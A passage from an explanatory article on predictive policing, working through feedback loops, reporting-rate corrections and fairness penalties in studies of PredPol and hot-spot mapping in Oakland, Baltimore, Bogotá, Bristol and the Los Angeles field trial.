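κ = (weight of reports × the two areas' reporting rates added together) ÷ (weight of discoveries × the difference between their discovery rates).

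The next table uses a larger difference, with rates of 10% in A and 30% in B, and assumes that both kinds of record match the true rates. A should get 25% of the patrols. With equal weights, κ is (0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2) = 2.

| Weight of victim reports | Patrols to A | Patrols to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 4.7% | 95.3% |
| 0.5 | 17.7% | 82.3% |
| 0.9 | 24.0% | 76.0% |
| 1 | 25% | 75% |

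Giving reports even a small weight prevents patrols from abandoning A, but some error remains as long as discoveries are given any weight. Drug possession belongs near the top of this table and robbery near the bottom.

The table's most doubtful assumption is that residents of both areas report the same share of crime. Policing can also raise or lower the reporting rate. Isaac cites a study of 26 large American cities in which 10% more officers per resident was associated with a 1.54% rise in the reporting rate for household thefts. He also cites a study of Milwaukee that found 22,200 fewer emergency calls from minority neighbourhoods after police officers beat a man named Frank Jude. A simulation for Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, covered in the next section, tests how unequal reporting affects a forecast.

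### A correction for unequal patrols

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction in which an officer who finds a crime draws a second ball and adds a new one to the urn only if the second ball is the other colour. Police therefore discard a larger share of the discovered crimes in areas they visit more often.

Suppose B gets 900 of 1,000 visits and A gets 100. With rates of 11% and 10%, police find 99 crimes in B and 10 in A. They keep 10% of the finds from B, or 9.9 on average, and 90% of those from A, or 9. The ratio of 9.9 to 9 is 11 to 10, the same as the ratio of the crime rates. The correction works at any split because, if x is B's share of the urn, the chances of adding a ball are

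for B: x × 11% × (1 − x)
for A: (1 − x) × 10% × x,

and x × (1 − x) cancels when one is divided by the other.

In this example, police discard 83% of the crimes they discovered. They could instead keep every record and give it less weight the more often they visit the area, as survey statisticians do when some people are more likely to be sampled than others. In a dataset that mixes discovered and reported crimes, the discarding applies only to discovered crimes. Reports from the unpatrolled area keep their full weight, to make up for the crimes officers would have discovered there.

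Ensign and colleagues tested the correction on Lum and Isaac's Oakland data. They used the two areas with the most recorded drug incidents, 609 and 379, and a third chosen at random, with 7. The survey-based estimates for the three areas were 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 drug offences a day. The first area had 87 times as many recorded incidents as the third but only 1.6 times as many estimated offences. Dividing patrols in proportion to estimated offences would give the first area 56.7% of patrols when paired with the second and 61.0% when paired with the third.

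When the urn used only discovered crimes, it sent every patrol to the first area. When it weighted discovered and reported crimes equally, the result was closer to the right split but still wrong. (The formula above gives about 60% and 66%.) The corrected urn settled near the right split in all cases.

Over 300 simulated runs of a year each, PredPol's own forecasts swung widely from run to run without settling on the right split. When Ensign and colleagues filtered its input, the forecasts were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct values. The filter requires no change to the software, so a police department could apply it without the vendor's help. But the department would need reliable records of which crimes officers discovered themselves, and the method assumes that patrols find crime in proportion to the true rate.

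*Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems* (2018) presents an algorithm that learns how common crime is from what officers discover and limits unfairness in how it assigns officers. In a test with data from Philadelphia's 21 police districts, the algorithm quickly came close to the best fair allocation. The test treated reported crime as the true amount of crime, so it couldn't reveal errors caused by unequal reporting.

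### Baltimore: PredPol against hot-spot policing

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, by Semsar, Waters and colleagues, compares PredPol with the older methods that police would probably use without it. The study covers Baltimore, where police adopted predictive tools around 2018. Neither Lum and Isaac nor Ensign and colleagues made this comparison.

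The older method is hot-spot mapping by kernel density estimation. It puts a small smooth hump on the map for every past crime and adds the humps together, so areas with many crimes stand out. One version in the study used the past month's crimes, which is closer to normal practice, and the other used a year's worth, to match the data PredPol received.

The dataset contains 207,447 crimes that Baltimore police recorded between 2019 and 2022, and the simulation covers 300 days from 1 January 2019. Semsar and colleagues ran it 20 times in each of eight settings and averaged the results. The settings combine 40 or 400 officers, all crimes or aggravated assaults only, and discovered crimes with or without victim reports. Each day the algorithm assigned officers to neighbourhoods. With k officers in a neighbourhood, the chance of detecting each crime there was

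1 − 0.5^k,

which is 50% for one officer, 75% for two and 87.5% for three. In the settings with reports, each crime also had a 40% chance of being reported. Detected and reported crimes then went into the next day's forecast.

PredPol was the most accurate method in seven of the eight settings and second in the other. It had the smallest gap between the average police shares of Black and White neighbourhoods in five settings. It also did best in six settings on a measure that compares each neighbourhood's share of police with its share of crime. The year-long hot-spot map usually had the largest racial gaps. These counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because the eight settings reuse the same city and the same 300 days.

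PredPol's advantage shrank over time. On the first day it was the most accurate in four settings, but by the last day the year-long hot-spot map led in six. The number of settings in which inequality grew was also highest, or joint highest, for PredPol:

| Inequality that grew over the 300 days | PredPol | One-month hot spots | One-year hot spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police numbers across all neighbourhoods | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
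| Police-to-crime ratio, Black and White neighbourhoods | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Police share, Black and White neighbourhoods | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

PredPol's inequality also grew fastest on most measures. The exception was the racial gap in police share, which grew fastest under the one-month hot-spot map in five settings. A city that replaced PredPol with ordinary hot-spot maps would therefore still have a feedback loop, and might start out with less accurate and less equal patrols.

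A narrowing racial gap in patrols was not always a good sign. Suppose Black neighbourhoods start with an average of three officers and White ones with two, and patrols shift towards the White neighbourhoods. The gap shrinks to zero, then reopens with more officers in White neighbourhoods. In every setting where a racial gap narrowed, patrols were moving towards the group that had fewer police at the start. If a simulation stops after 300 days, readers can mistake the initial narrowing for a lasting improvement.

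### Patrols in White neighbourhoods

When the data included all crimes, patrols shifted towards White neighbourhoods in most settings. Semsar and colleagues counted a neighbourhood as over-policed if its share of officers exceeded its share of crime. Most of the neighbourhoods that PredPol over-policed most often were White, including Mount Vernon and Canton. When the data included only aggravated assaults, PredPol's patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods. Nine of the ten most frequently over-policed neighbourhoods were then Black, including Sandtown-Winchester, and the exception was Downtown.

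The result for White neighbourhoods describes the direction of change, but Black neighbourhoods still had more police on average in most of the simulations. The assault settings are the relevant ones for predictions of violence, and their results are in the same direction as those of the Oakland study.

However, calling a neighbourhood "over-policed" assumes that the police records are complete. Suppose a neighbourhood has 5% of Baltimore's recorded crime but 8% of the crime that people actually commit. If it gets 7% of the officers, the simulation counts it as over-policed even though it has too few for its true level of crime. The Oakland study had an outside estimate of offending, although only for drugs, whereas the Baltimore study judged its forecasts against the same records that trained them.

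The detection rule also strengthens the feedback loop, because it implausibly assumes that a single officer detects half of all crimes in a neighbourhood, including those behind closed doors. The 40% reporting chance strengthens the loop further in the assault settings, because it is below the national figure of 69% for aggravated assault. Semsar and colleagues acknowledge that separate rates for each offence would be more realistic.

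The rule also favours spreading officers out, because the first officer in a neighbourhood adds 50 percentage points to the detection rate, the second 25 and the third 12.5. Settings with more evenly spread patrols tended to be more accurate, but this link may reflect the formula more than policing, because the study defines accuracy as the share of crimes that officers detect. The study found no such link between accuracy and racial fairness.

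*Unmasking Algorithmic Bias in Predictive Policing* (Barman and Barman, 2026) uses the same kind of detection rule in another simulation. Because the simulations share this kind of rule, agreement between them cannot confirm that real officers detect crime this way. Lum and Isaac set the effect of a patrol at 20%, and the Baltimore study derived it from the number of officers, but neither observed officers at work. A trial of PredPol in Los Angeles came closer by comparing arrests on days with different patrol plans.

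### Does the drift come from the model or the data?

*A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing* (Chapman, Grylls and colleagues, 2022) tested whether PredPol's algorithm could create hot spots where none existed. The researchers scattered simulated crimes at random over a grid of 1,600 squares, all with the same underlying rate. Police recorded at least a fixed share of the crimes in every square, usually 30%, and a larger share where the forecast was high. After 48 simulated days, the grid had split into heavily policed squares and neglected ones, and the split was visible by day 10. Chapman and colleagues conclude that the choice of model can create biased feedback loops even without biased data.

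One of their own tests weakens this conclusion. When they ran the algorithm without letting patrols create records, it correctly treated the random crimes as an even background and no loop developed. The loop therefore needed both the model and records that depended on where police went.

The rule for sending patrols also strengthened the feedback loop. Squares with forecasts two standard deviations below the average got no extra recording, and those two standard deviations above it got the maximum. A square's treatment depended on how its forecast compared with the others, even if all the forecasts were close together. Chance always produces some differences between squares. If each square has 50 crimes in the first five days and police record 20% of them, the average is 10 records, but among 1,600 squares dozens will have 16 or more and dozens will have 4 or fewer.

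Semsar and colleagues object that only the ten top-ranked areas received police in this experiment, so patrols would have concentrated somewhere even if the model had ranked every area equally. The paper reporting the experiment describes a gradual increase in recording across the grid. Either way, both the deployment rule and the forecast contributed to the hot spots.

When Chapman and colleagues raised the share of crimes that police recorded everywhere and lowered the maximum that patrols could add, the squares no longer split into two groups. This agrees with the urn model, in which victim reports weaken the loop. A test with more realistic crime numbers was inconclusive. The loop was weaker, but there were so few crimes that the records hardly matched the simulated truth. (The paper calls the test area, Hackney, part of Kent, but Hackney is in London.)

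The Baltimore results suggest that the model and the data both matter. The same records produced different racial gaps under PredPol and hot-spot mapping, and changing the records from assaults to all crimes reversed the direction of PredPol's drift. Officers can also distort the data by misclassifying crimes, as the internal investigation in Washington found. Brantingham, who had helped develop the algorithm behind PredPol, simulated this in *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing* by removing or adding 2% to 20% of crimes. According to Semsar and colleagues' summary, downgrading had to be substantial before it noticeably changed the model's parameters, while upgrading did so at 10%.

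That test checks whether the parameters moved by more than one standard deviation, which is a poor guide to fairness because a small change can alter which areas get patrols if their forecasts are close together. It also concerns errors in officers' records, whereas the feedback loop can grow even when every record is accurate. A department could break the loop by leaving crimes that officers discover themselves out of the forecast, but the forecast would then depend entirely on which victims and witnesses call the police.

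## Bogotá and Bristol: unequal reporting and attempts to correct for it

Some vendors say their forecasts already leave out the crimes that officers discover. Azavea, which created the HunchLab forecasting software, said its crime data came from victims' reports rather than arrests. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) simulates crime in Bogotá, Colombia, to test whether such forecasts treat areas equally. Victims in some districts of the city are more than twice as likely to report a crime to the police as victims in others.

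The figures come from Bogotá's chamber of commerce, which surveys about 10,000 residents of the city's 19 urban districts twice a year, asking whether they have been victims of a crime and whether they reported it. In the first half of 2014, the share of residents who had been victims ranged from 5% to 18% across the districts, and the reporting rate from 13% to 33%. The table shows eight of the districts, and the last column is the product of the two rates.

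| District | Population | Victims | Reporting rate | Residents who reported a crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 501,999 | 18% | 13% | 2.3% |
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 374,246 | 12% | 15% | 1.8% |
| Suba | 1,218,513 | 5% | 19% | 1.0% |
| Engativá | 887,080 | 11% | 20% | 2.2% |
| Kennedy | 1,088,443 | 13% | 28% | 3.6% |
| Puente Aranda | 258,287 | 14% | 32% | 4.5% |
| Antonio Nariño | 109,176 | 15% | 33% | 5.0% |
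| Usme | 457,302 | 9% | 33% | 3.0% |

A median label based on the last column would be badly wrong. Usaquén has the highest victimisation rate of all 19 districts, but its reported rate is the sixth lowest, so it would count as low-crime. Usme has half Usaquén's victimisation rate and would count as high-crime. (The survey covers all kinds of crime, so these would not be labels for violence.)

### Losing hot spots without a feedback loop

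The survey does not give the place and date of each crime, so Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crimes in three steps:

1. They generated crimes across the city with a process like the one PredPol assumes, in which each crime can trigger others nearby.
2. In each district, they deleted crimes at random until the total matched the district's population and victimisation rate. The remainder served as the true crimes.
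3. They deleted more crimes at random, keeping only the share that victims would report, such as 13% in Usaquén and 28% in Kennedy.

Akpinar and colleagues then trained each of two forecasting models twice on about four years of this data, once on all the true crimes and once on only the reported ones. One model closely resembles PredPol's algorithm. The other is a moving average, which predicts crime in each grid square from that square's own recent counts. On each of 189 days, the models picked the 50 one-kilometre squares with the highest forecasts, about 5.7% of the city.

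Using all the crimes, the PredPol-like model gave every district about the right number of hot spots. Using only the reported crimes, it gave Usaquén 20.4% of the hot spots it should have had and Kennedy 126.1%. The moving average had similar errors, so they came from the data rather than PredPol's formula.

The models only rank squares against each other, so uneven reporting can put them in the wrong order. Suppose a square in Usaquén has 0.8 crimes a day and a square in Kennedy has 0.4. If victims report 13% of crimes in Usaquén and 28% in Kennedy, the police record about 0.10 crimes a day in the Usaquén square and 0.11 in the Kennedy square, so the model ranks the Kennedy square as more dangerous even though it has half as much crime. To rank equally, a square in Usaquén needs 28 ÷ 13 ≈ 2.2 times as much crime as one in Kennedy. The simulation produced a similar gap. On average, a square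 needed at least 0.27 true crimes a day to become a hot spot in Kennedy, 0.62 in Usaquén and 0.73 in Rafael Uribe Uribe.

The simulation contains no patrols, so police activity cannot change the records, and the error is present from the first forecast. Real patrols might deter crime or change people's willingness to report it, but Akpinar and colleagues left out both effects.

The harm also differs from the one in Oakland, where the worry was too much policing, because Usaquén's residents would get too little protection. They are the most likely in the city to be victims, yet they would lose about four-fifths of the hot-spot patrols that an accurate forecast would send them. Because the models always pick 50 squares, those patrols go to districts where more victims report crimes, and Akpinar and colleagues describe the result there as over-policing.

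The neglected districts include both wealthy and poor ones. Usaquén is one of Bogotá's wealthiest, while Ciudad Bolívar has large slums. Both have reporting rates below the average of 22.7%, with Ciudad Bolívar's at 17%. Akpinar and colleagues suggest that Usaquén's rate may be low partly because a high proportion of its crime is burglary and theft, which victims may see as less serious.

The study used no real police forecasts, but its scenario is realistic. Dulce, Ramirez and Riascos had already built a model of the same kind for Bogotá, and their paper *Efficient allocation of law enforcement resources using predictive police patrolling* (2018) reported partial results from using it in the field.

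### Dividing by the reporting rate

An obvious correction is to divide each square's forecast by its district's reporting rate. Akpinar and colleagues tried this under ideal conditions, since they knew the exact rates they had used to delete crimes. Many districts then got about the right number of hot spots, but not always in the right squares. In Engativá, the amount of crime needed to make a square a hot spot ended up further from the correct level than before the adjustment.

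The correction is unreliable for small areas because they produce few reports. Suppose five crimes take place in a square in Usaquén in one week. With a reporting rate of 13%, there is a 50% chance that the police hear of none of them, and dividing zero by 0.13 still gives zero. If the police hear of one, the corrected count is 7.7. Two equally dangerous squares can therefore look very different, and the correction magnifies the difference.

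Akpinar and colleagues conclude that a full correction would need a reporting rate for every square, which would mean surveying hundreds of small areas separately. But in their simulation, all victims in a district were equally likely to report, so surveying each square would only have found the district's rate again. More reports per square, for example from a longer period, would have helped more. In a real city, reporting probably varies within districts too, so a correction would have to deal with that variation as well as the small number of reports per square.

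*Likelihood-Free Estimation for Spatiotemporal Hawkes processes with missing data* (Das, Banerjee and Sun, 2025) uses the known reporting rates while fitting the model rather than afterwards. The method simulates crimes, deletes the share that victims in each district would not report, and compares the remainder with the reported data. It adjusts the model until a neural network can no longer distinguish the two. In a simulation based on Bogotá, the fitted model found eight of the ten areas with the most expected crime. Over 27 versions of the simulation, it found an average of 74.8% of these areas.

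However, Das and colleagues ranked the areas by the crimes that victims would report. Their test shows that the method can recover the pattern of reports, but a police department that used this ranking would still favour districts like Kennedy. To find the areas with the most actual crime, the department would have to skip the method's final step, which deletes unreported crimes. The method also requires the reporting rates in advance. Das and colleagues note that without them, the data may not be enough to determine the model.

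### Equalising patrols

A model can also aim for equal patrols without estimating how much crime is missing. Mohler, Raje and colleagues (2018), in *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing*, built demographic parity into a PredPol-like model. For each racial group they calculated a patrol level:

patrol level = average number of the group's residents living in the day's hot spots ÷ number of the group's residents in the city.

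The unfairness score F is the sum of the squared differences in patrol level between each pair of groups. Training then looks for the model with the highest value of

fit to the recorded crimes − χ × F,

where χ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the hot spots contain 2% of a city's white residents and 5% of its Black residents. With only these two groups, F is 0.03², or 0.0009. That is tiny, which helps to explain why Mohler and colleagues set χ at 100 million.

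They trained the model on crimes recorded in Indianapolis in 2012 and tested it on 2013, picking 50 squares of 300 by 300 metres each day. Without the penalty, Black residents received 1.5 to 2.5 times as much patrol per person as white residents, and Hispanic residents two to four times as much. With the penalty, patrol levels were close to equal for robbery and car theft, but for aggravated assault and burglary they were still 20–35% higher for Black and Hispanic residents.

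To measure accuracy, Mohler and colleagues divided the share of crimes that fell in the hot spots by the hot spots' share of the city's area. A score of 1 means the model did no better than picking squares at random. Depending on the crime, the model without the penalty scored 30% to 250% higher than the penalised model, which still scored between 6 and more than 15.

The criminologist Wheeler (2018) suggests a similar trade-off in *New preprint*, giving a hypothetical example in which perfectly equal patrols cut the yield of a patrol plan from 30 crimes to 17. Wheeler thinks the best a police department can hope for is the more modest goal of showing that its forecasts do not make existing racial disparities worse.

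Whether the lost accuracy matters depends on why the recorded rates differ. Mohler and colleagues explain that if biased arrests inflated the crime figures in minority areas, the loss is partly an illusion, because the original model was only good at predicting the bias. If those areas really have more victims, the penalty takes police away from people who need them. Mohler and colleagues don't try to decide between these explanations. Victims report most robberies and aggravated assaults, so for those crimes the second danger deserves more weight than it would for drug offences. (Mohler and one co-author, Brantingham, had co-founded PredPol and sat on its board.)

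The penalty would not reliably help a place like Usaquén either. The penalty compares racial groups, and Akpinar and colleagues had no data on the race of the people surveyed. If each group lived partly in high-reporting districts and partly in low-reporting ones, patrols could be equal between groups and still miss the squares with the most crime.

### Guessing the reporting rate from census data

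In *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction*, Wu and Frias-Martinez (2024) tried to learn reporting rates without a victim survey. They used crimes recorded in Baltimore, Minneapolis, Austin and Chicago in 2020 to predict which census tracts (small areas that the US census uses) would be hot spots the next day.

Wu and Frias-Martinez's model has two neural networks. One predicts the true number of crimes from past records and mobile-phone data on people's movements. The other predicts the reporting rate from census data, which for violent crime include poverty, the share of residents born abroad and the share who speak no English. They train the networks by multiplying the two predictions and comparing the result with the number of recorded crimes. To make a forecast, they use only the first network and flag the tracts where it predicts more crime than the city's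 mean.

The weakness is that training checks only the product of the estimated number of crimes and the estimated reporting rate. A tract with four recorded crimes could have had five crimes and a reporting rate of 80%, or ten crimes and a rate of 40%, and either would fit exactly. Giving the two networks different inputs helps to separate crime from reporting, but factors such as poverty can affect both, and the past records given to the first network already reflect under-reporting. Wu and Frias-Martinez did not check the inferred rates against a survey.

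They tested fairness in 48 combinations of city, racial group and fairness measure, and counted an improvement when the gap between a minority group and white residents shrank by more than 5%. Compared with an uncorrected model, the correction improved fairness in 85% of the combinations for violent crime and 69% for property crime. They also tested a fairness penalty for comparison. The next table gives each model's F1 score for violent crime. The score has a maximum of 1 and is high only when a model flags most of the tracts with recorded crime and few of the others.

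| City | No correction | Fairness penalty | Inferred reporting rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | 0.410 | 0.372 | 0.366 |
| Minneapolis | 0.331 | 0.213 | 0.287 |
| Austin | 0.201 | 0.090 | 0.151 |
| Chicago | 0.286 | 0.199 | 0.215 |

The lower scores in the last column are hard to interpret. Wu and Frias-Martinez acknowledge that if the model correctly flags a tract where nobody reported the crimes, the test counts this as a mistake. The scores could therefore have fallen because the correction worked or because it was a bad one, and the recorded data cannot show which.

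Wu and Frias-Martinez report that the correction reduced the share of minority residents living in predicted hot spots, which gives some reason to doubt it. Research they cite links under-reporting to low incomes and racially mixed communities. If crime in minority neighbourhoods is under-reported, a correction should usually raise the predictions there. The second network may have attributed some real crime to a high reporting rate.

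### Bristol: rebalancing the data

*Failing on Bias Mitigation* (Bo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested four standard fairness methods on public data from Bristol City Council in England. The target is the number of recorded crimes of a given type per 1,000 residents in a year in each of the city's 34 wards (voting districts). It ranges from 0 to 476.6, with no cut-off between high-crime and low-crime wards.

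The features include jobs, school absence, free school meals and census data on race and religion. Bo and colleagues trained a neural network, a decision tree, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) and gradient boosting (which adds trees one at a time to correct earlier errors). In one version of the experiment they trained on data from 2016 to 2021 and tested on 2022, and in the other they split all the years at random.

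Bo and colleagues did use a cut-off in their fairness test. For each racial or religious group, they split the wards at the midpoint between the group's lowest and highest share of a ward's population, then compared the model's average error in the "low" and "high" wards. When tested on 2022 data, the random forest was off by an average of 2.7 crimes per 1,000 residents in wards with a low share of Chinese residents and 17.2 in those with a high share, a gap of 14.5.

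The four methods all change the training data or its weights:

- Oversampling repeats examples from the smaller group of wards.
- MixUp creates new examples by averaging pairs of existing ones from the same group.
- Perturbation repeats examples with small random changes.
- Reweighting gives the smaller group more influence during training.

Bo and colleagues called a method effective if it reduced the gap by more than 25%. Their results table covers four racial and religious groups, and only 9 of its 128 results meet this threshold. In more than half of the results, the gap grew. The worst result came from reweighting with a decision tree, which increased the gap for Chinese residents from 11.5 to 45.4.

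Bo and colleagues attribute these failures to the data. More than half of the features changed significantly between 2016 and 2022. The government changed the rules on free school meals in 2018, and recorded crime fell during the Covid lockdowns. The racial and religious data all came from the 2021 census, so they did not capture year-to-year population changes. Bo and colleagues also argue that the features reflect long-standing inequality. When they removed race and religion from the neural network's inputs, the gap for Chinese residents barely changed, from 13.4 to 13.5, probably because other features carry similar information. *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024) proposes going further by reducing the influence of every variable moderately or strongly associated with race.

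Changes over time cannot be the whole explanation, because the methods also failed in 58 of the 64 results from the random split, where training and test data came from the same years. The Chinese gap may have more to do with predicting crime in a city centre than with Chinese residents. Less than 1% of residents are Chinese in most wards, but the share in Central is 7.6%, so the midpoint is about 4% and Central may be the only ward in the "high" group. City centres tend to have high recorded crime rates because they draw many visitors, and the same percentage error is larger in absolute terms where the rate is higher. An error of 10% is 4 crimes per 1,000 residents where the rate is 40, but 40 where the rate is 400. Copying Central's data does not help the model learn from other city centres, because it only repeats the same ward.

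None of the four methods estimates how much crime is missing from the records. Even if one had closed the gap, the model would only have predicted police records equally well in both groups of wards.

### Finding the recorded share

To correct the records themselves, researchers need an outside estimate of each area's recorded share. After setting aside discovered crime, they can calculate

estimated true rate = recorded rate ÷ estimated recorded share.

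Victim surveys are the most direct source of data on reporting, but they do not show what officers do with a report, and most group victims by home address rather than by where the crime took place.

A bigger obstacle is that the survey is too small to estimate reporting rates precisely. If Bogotá's 10,000 respondents were spread evenly, each district would have about 526. In Usaquén, about 95 of them would be victims, and only 12 would have reported the crime. The 95% confidence interval for the reporting rate would then run from about 8% to 21%, so the true number of crimes could be from 5 to 13 times the reported number. Estimating the rate to within two percentage points would require about 1,100 victims, or some 6,000 respondents, in Usaquén alone. If the existing sample were spread over the one-kilometre squares, each square would have about 11 respondents, of whom one or two would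 be victims.

Hospital records include people who were injured but never called the police. However, they leave out robberies and threats that cause no injury, and they may give a patient's address but not where the attack took place. Small counts also vary by chance, so a town hospital that treats an average of 100 assault victims a year can treat about 20 more or fewer in a given year for no other reason. Gunshot sensors record exact places and times, and Ang and colleagues used them to follow changes in willingness to call the police. But sensors don't detect attacks without a gun, and a city that installs them only where it expects shootings can't use them to compare those areas with the rest.

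Correcting with a wrong estimate can be worse than not correcting at all. Fenton and Garley, the two invented towns in the Washington section, both had a true rate of 600, with recorded shares of 55% and 75%. If a survey put Fenton's share at 45%, its corrected rate would be 733, and it would wrongly appear more violent than Garley. An error of the same size matters much more when the share is low, so corrections are least reliable in the areas that most need them. Estimating a 13% share as 8% inflates the corrected rate by 63%, while estimating a 75% share as 70% inflates it by 7%.

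The share of crimes that victims report can also change after the survey. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026) simulates Bolivia and makes the chance that victims report a crime depend on their trust in institutions, so a reform that raises trust can increase police records without any increase in crime. If a district has 1,000 crimes a year and its reporting rate rises from 13% to 20%, reports rise from 130 to 200. A department that still divides reports by 13% would estimate 1,538 crimes and might conclude that the reform had failed.

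A city with a good victim survey may not need to correct its police records to label whole districts. The same 526 respondents yield only a vague estimate of Usaquén's reporting rate, but they put its victimisation rate between about 15% and 21%, which is much more precise than the corrected records. The city could base the label on that figure and use police records only for details the survey is too small to show.

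Where no such survey exists, police records can at least help decide where to start one. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (Valverde-Rebaza, Pérez-Collado and colleagues, 2026) divided Mexico City into 1,058 areas, compared each with others whose records showed similar timing and types of crime, and flagged the 53 that differed most from their peers. The top-ranked area, in the Milpa Alta district, had 33 recorded crimes, compared with 60 expected from its peers. Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues stress that this could mean less reporting or less crime, and that areas which all under-report in the same way would look normal. The five highest-ranked areas had only 32 to 45 recorded crimes each in about nine years, so chance may account for part of their unusual profiles.

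## Los Angeles and Plainfield: PredPol in the field

The simulations of Oakland, Baltimore and Bogotá used PredPol's algorithm or something close to it, but no real officers patrolled the predicted locations. In Los Angeles, officers patrolled locations predicted by the algorithm in a randomised trial between 2011 and 2013. Journalists later obtained millions of forecasts that PredPol had sent to police departments, and were able to check those for Plainfield, New Jersey, against reported crimes.

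### How the algorithm chooses its boxes

The Los Angeles version divided each police division into squares of 150 by 150 metres, about the size of a city block. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) used the same formula as the Oakland simulation. A square's forecast is its background rate, μ, plus θω × e^(−ω × days since the crime) for each past crime there. The formula uses only the times and places of recorded crimes, not census data or information about race.

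The algorithm can't observe which crimes belong to the background and which followed from an earlier crime. It starts with a guess, then repeats two steps until the numbers stop changing:

1. For each recorded crime, it calculates the probability that the crime belonged to the background.
2. It adds up these probabilities for each square and divides by the 365 days of data to get a new background rate. It also re-estimates θ and ω from all the squares together.

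In an invented example, a square has had eight recorded crimes in the past year, the last two of them ten days ago and yesterday, and the current estimates are μ = 0.02, θ = 0.4 and ω = 0.2. When yesterday's crime happened, the background contributed 0.020 to the rate and the crime nine days earlier contributed 0.013. The probability that yesterday's crime belonged to the background is therefore 0.020 ÷ 0.033, or about 60%, so that crime counts as 0.6 of a background crime. If the probabilities for all eight crimes add up to 7.3, the background rate is 7.3 ÷ 365 = 0.020, the same as before, so this estimate has settled.

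Today's forecast for the square is

0.020 + 0.065 (yesterday's crime) + 0.011 (the crime ten days ago) = 0.096 crimes per day.

The square's current forecast is almost five times the background rate. After two more weeks without a crime, it would fall to 0.025. A square with twice the background rate but no recent crimes would have a forecast of 0.040, so it would rank below this one today but above it in two weeks.

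### The top twenty as a label

Early each morning the software ranked the squares and put the top 20 in each division on a map for officers. "Top 20" is a relative label, like the median label, but with a much higher cut-off. Foothill Division has the area of about 5,300 squares, so the top 20 covered 0.38% of it. In Southwest Division, which is smaller, they covered 1.3%.

As with the median, the software flags the same number of places however little crime there is. The cut-off also differs between divisions, so a square that just misses the list in a busy division may have a higher forecast than one on the list in a quiet division. Slack and colleagues' separate state medians had the same effect on towns.

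The algorithm's boxes could move every shift, but most stayed in place. In Southwest, 97% reappeared the next day and 62% were still there 30 days later, compared with 27% and 3% of the human analyst's boxes. A flagged block was therefore likely to stay flagged for weeks, which suggests that the background rate affects the list more than the temporary rises do.

### The Los Angeles trial

The trial ran for 510 days in total across three divisions: 124 in Foothill, 152 in North Hollywood and 234 in Southwest. Each day the algorithm and a crime analyst separately chose 20 boxes for each map, and officers received one of the two sets at random. The maps looked alike apart from the positions of the boxes, and neither officers nor commanders knew that there were two kinds. Officers chose their own tactics and were told to "get in the box" whenever they had time to spare.

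The trial targeted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, so it did not test forecasts of violent crime. Police learn of the targeted offences mostly from victims' reports, which makes a feedback loop less likely than in the Oakland drug data.

To measure accuracy without the influence of patrols, Mohler and colleagues counted the crimes in boxes that officers had not been told about. They did the same in two divisions of the Kent police in England, where officers received no forecasts.

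| Test area | Crimes inside the algorithm's boxes | Crimes inside the analyst's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 46 of 986 (4.7%) | 20 of 933 (2.1%) |
| Maidstone, Kent | 60 of 615 (9.8%) | 42 of 615 (6.8%) |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 39 of 576 (6.8%) | 23 of 576 (4.0%) |

Boxes placed at random would have caught about 1% of the crimes in Southwest and 0.1% in Kent. The algorithm did better than the analyst in all three places, by more than chance would readily explain. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the Kent test included violence. The description of the target crimes lists it, but the notes to the results leave it out.)

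The analysts were not a demanding standard, however. A map based only on the past seven days' crime counts would have predicted 2.9% of the crimes in Southwest, more than the analyst did. Depending on the division, 8% to 19% of the analysts' boxes were in squares that had no crime during the whole experiment. A map of the past year's crimes would have been a harder test, since the algorithm also had a year of data. The only maps the trial compared with the algorithm covered three or seven days, although Mohler and colleagues cite earlier work in which a similar model outperformed long-term maps of homicide.

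### The effect on crime

Mohler and colleagues report that patrols guided by the algorithm reduced crime by 7.4%. They did not get this figure by comparing algorithm days with analyst days. They fitted a line to the data from each kind of day:

crimes in the division that day = division's average without box patrols + β × minutes that officers spent in the boxes.

On algorithm days, β was about −0.98 crimes per 1,000 minutes. At the average amount of patrol, this comes to 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, or 7.4% of the 58 expected without patrols in the boxes. On analyst days, β was −0.47, which was not statistically significant.

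The weakness of this method is that the random draw determined the map but not the patrol time. Officers answered calls first and visited boxes when they were free, so on a day with many burglaries they probably had less time for the boxes. Crime would then be higher on days with little patrolling even if the patrols prevented nothing. This problem should affect both kinds of day, so comparing them might show whether the algorithm added something. The link was stronger on algorithm days, but the difference between the two values of β is 0.51, with a standard error of about 0.67, so it could easily be due to chance.

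The paper's accuracy tables also contain the crime totals needed for a direct comparison, which does respect the random draw.

| Division | Target crimes per algorithm day | Target crimes per analyst day |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 5.6 (346 in 62 days) | 5.6 (347 in 62 days) |
| North Hollywood | 8.7 (611 in 70 days) | 8.9 (732 in 82 days) |
| Southwest | 8.4 (981 in 117 days) | 8.4 (986 in 117 days) |

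After adjusting for the different numbers of days, crime was about 1% lower on algorithm days than on analyst days. With roughly 2,000 crimes on each side, chance alone could produce a difference of about 6% in either direction. The trial therefore doesn't show that the algorithm outperformed the analysts, though a modest advantage remains possible.

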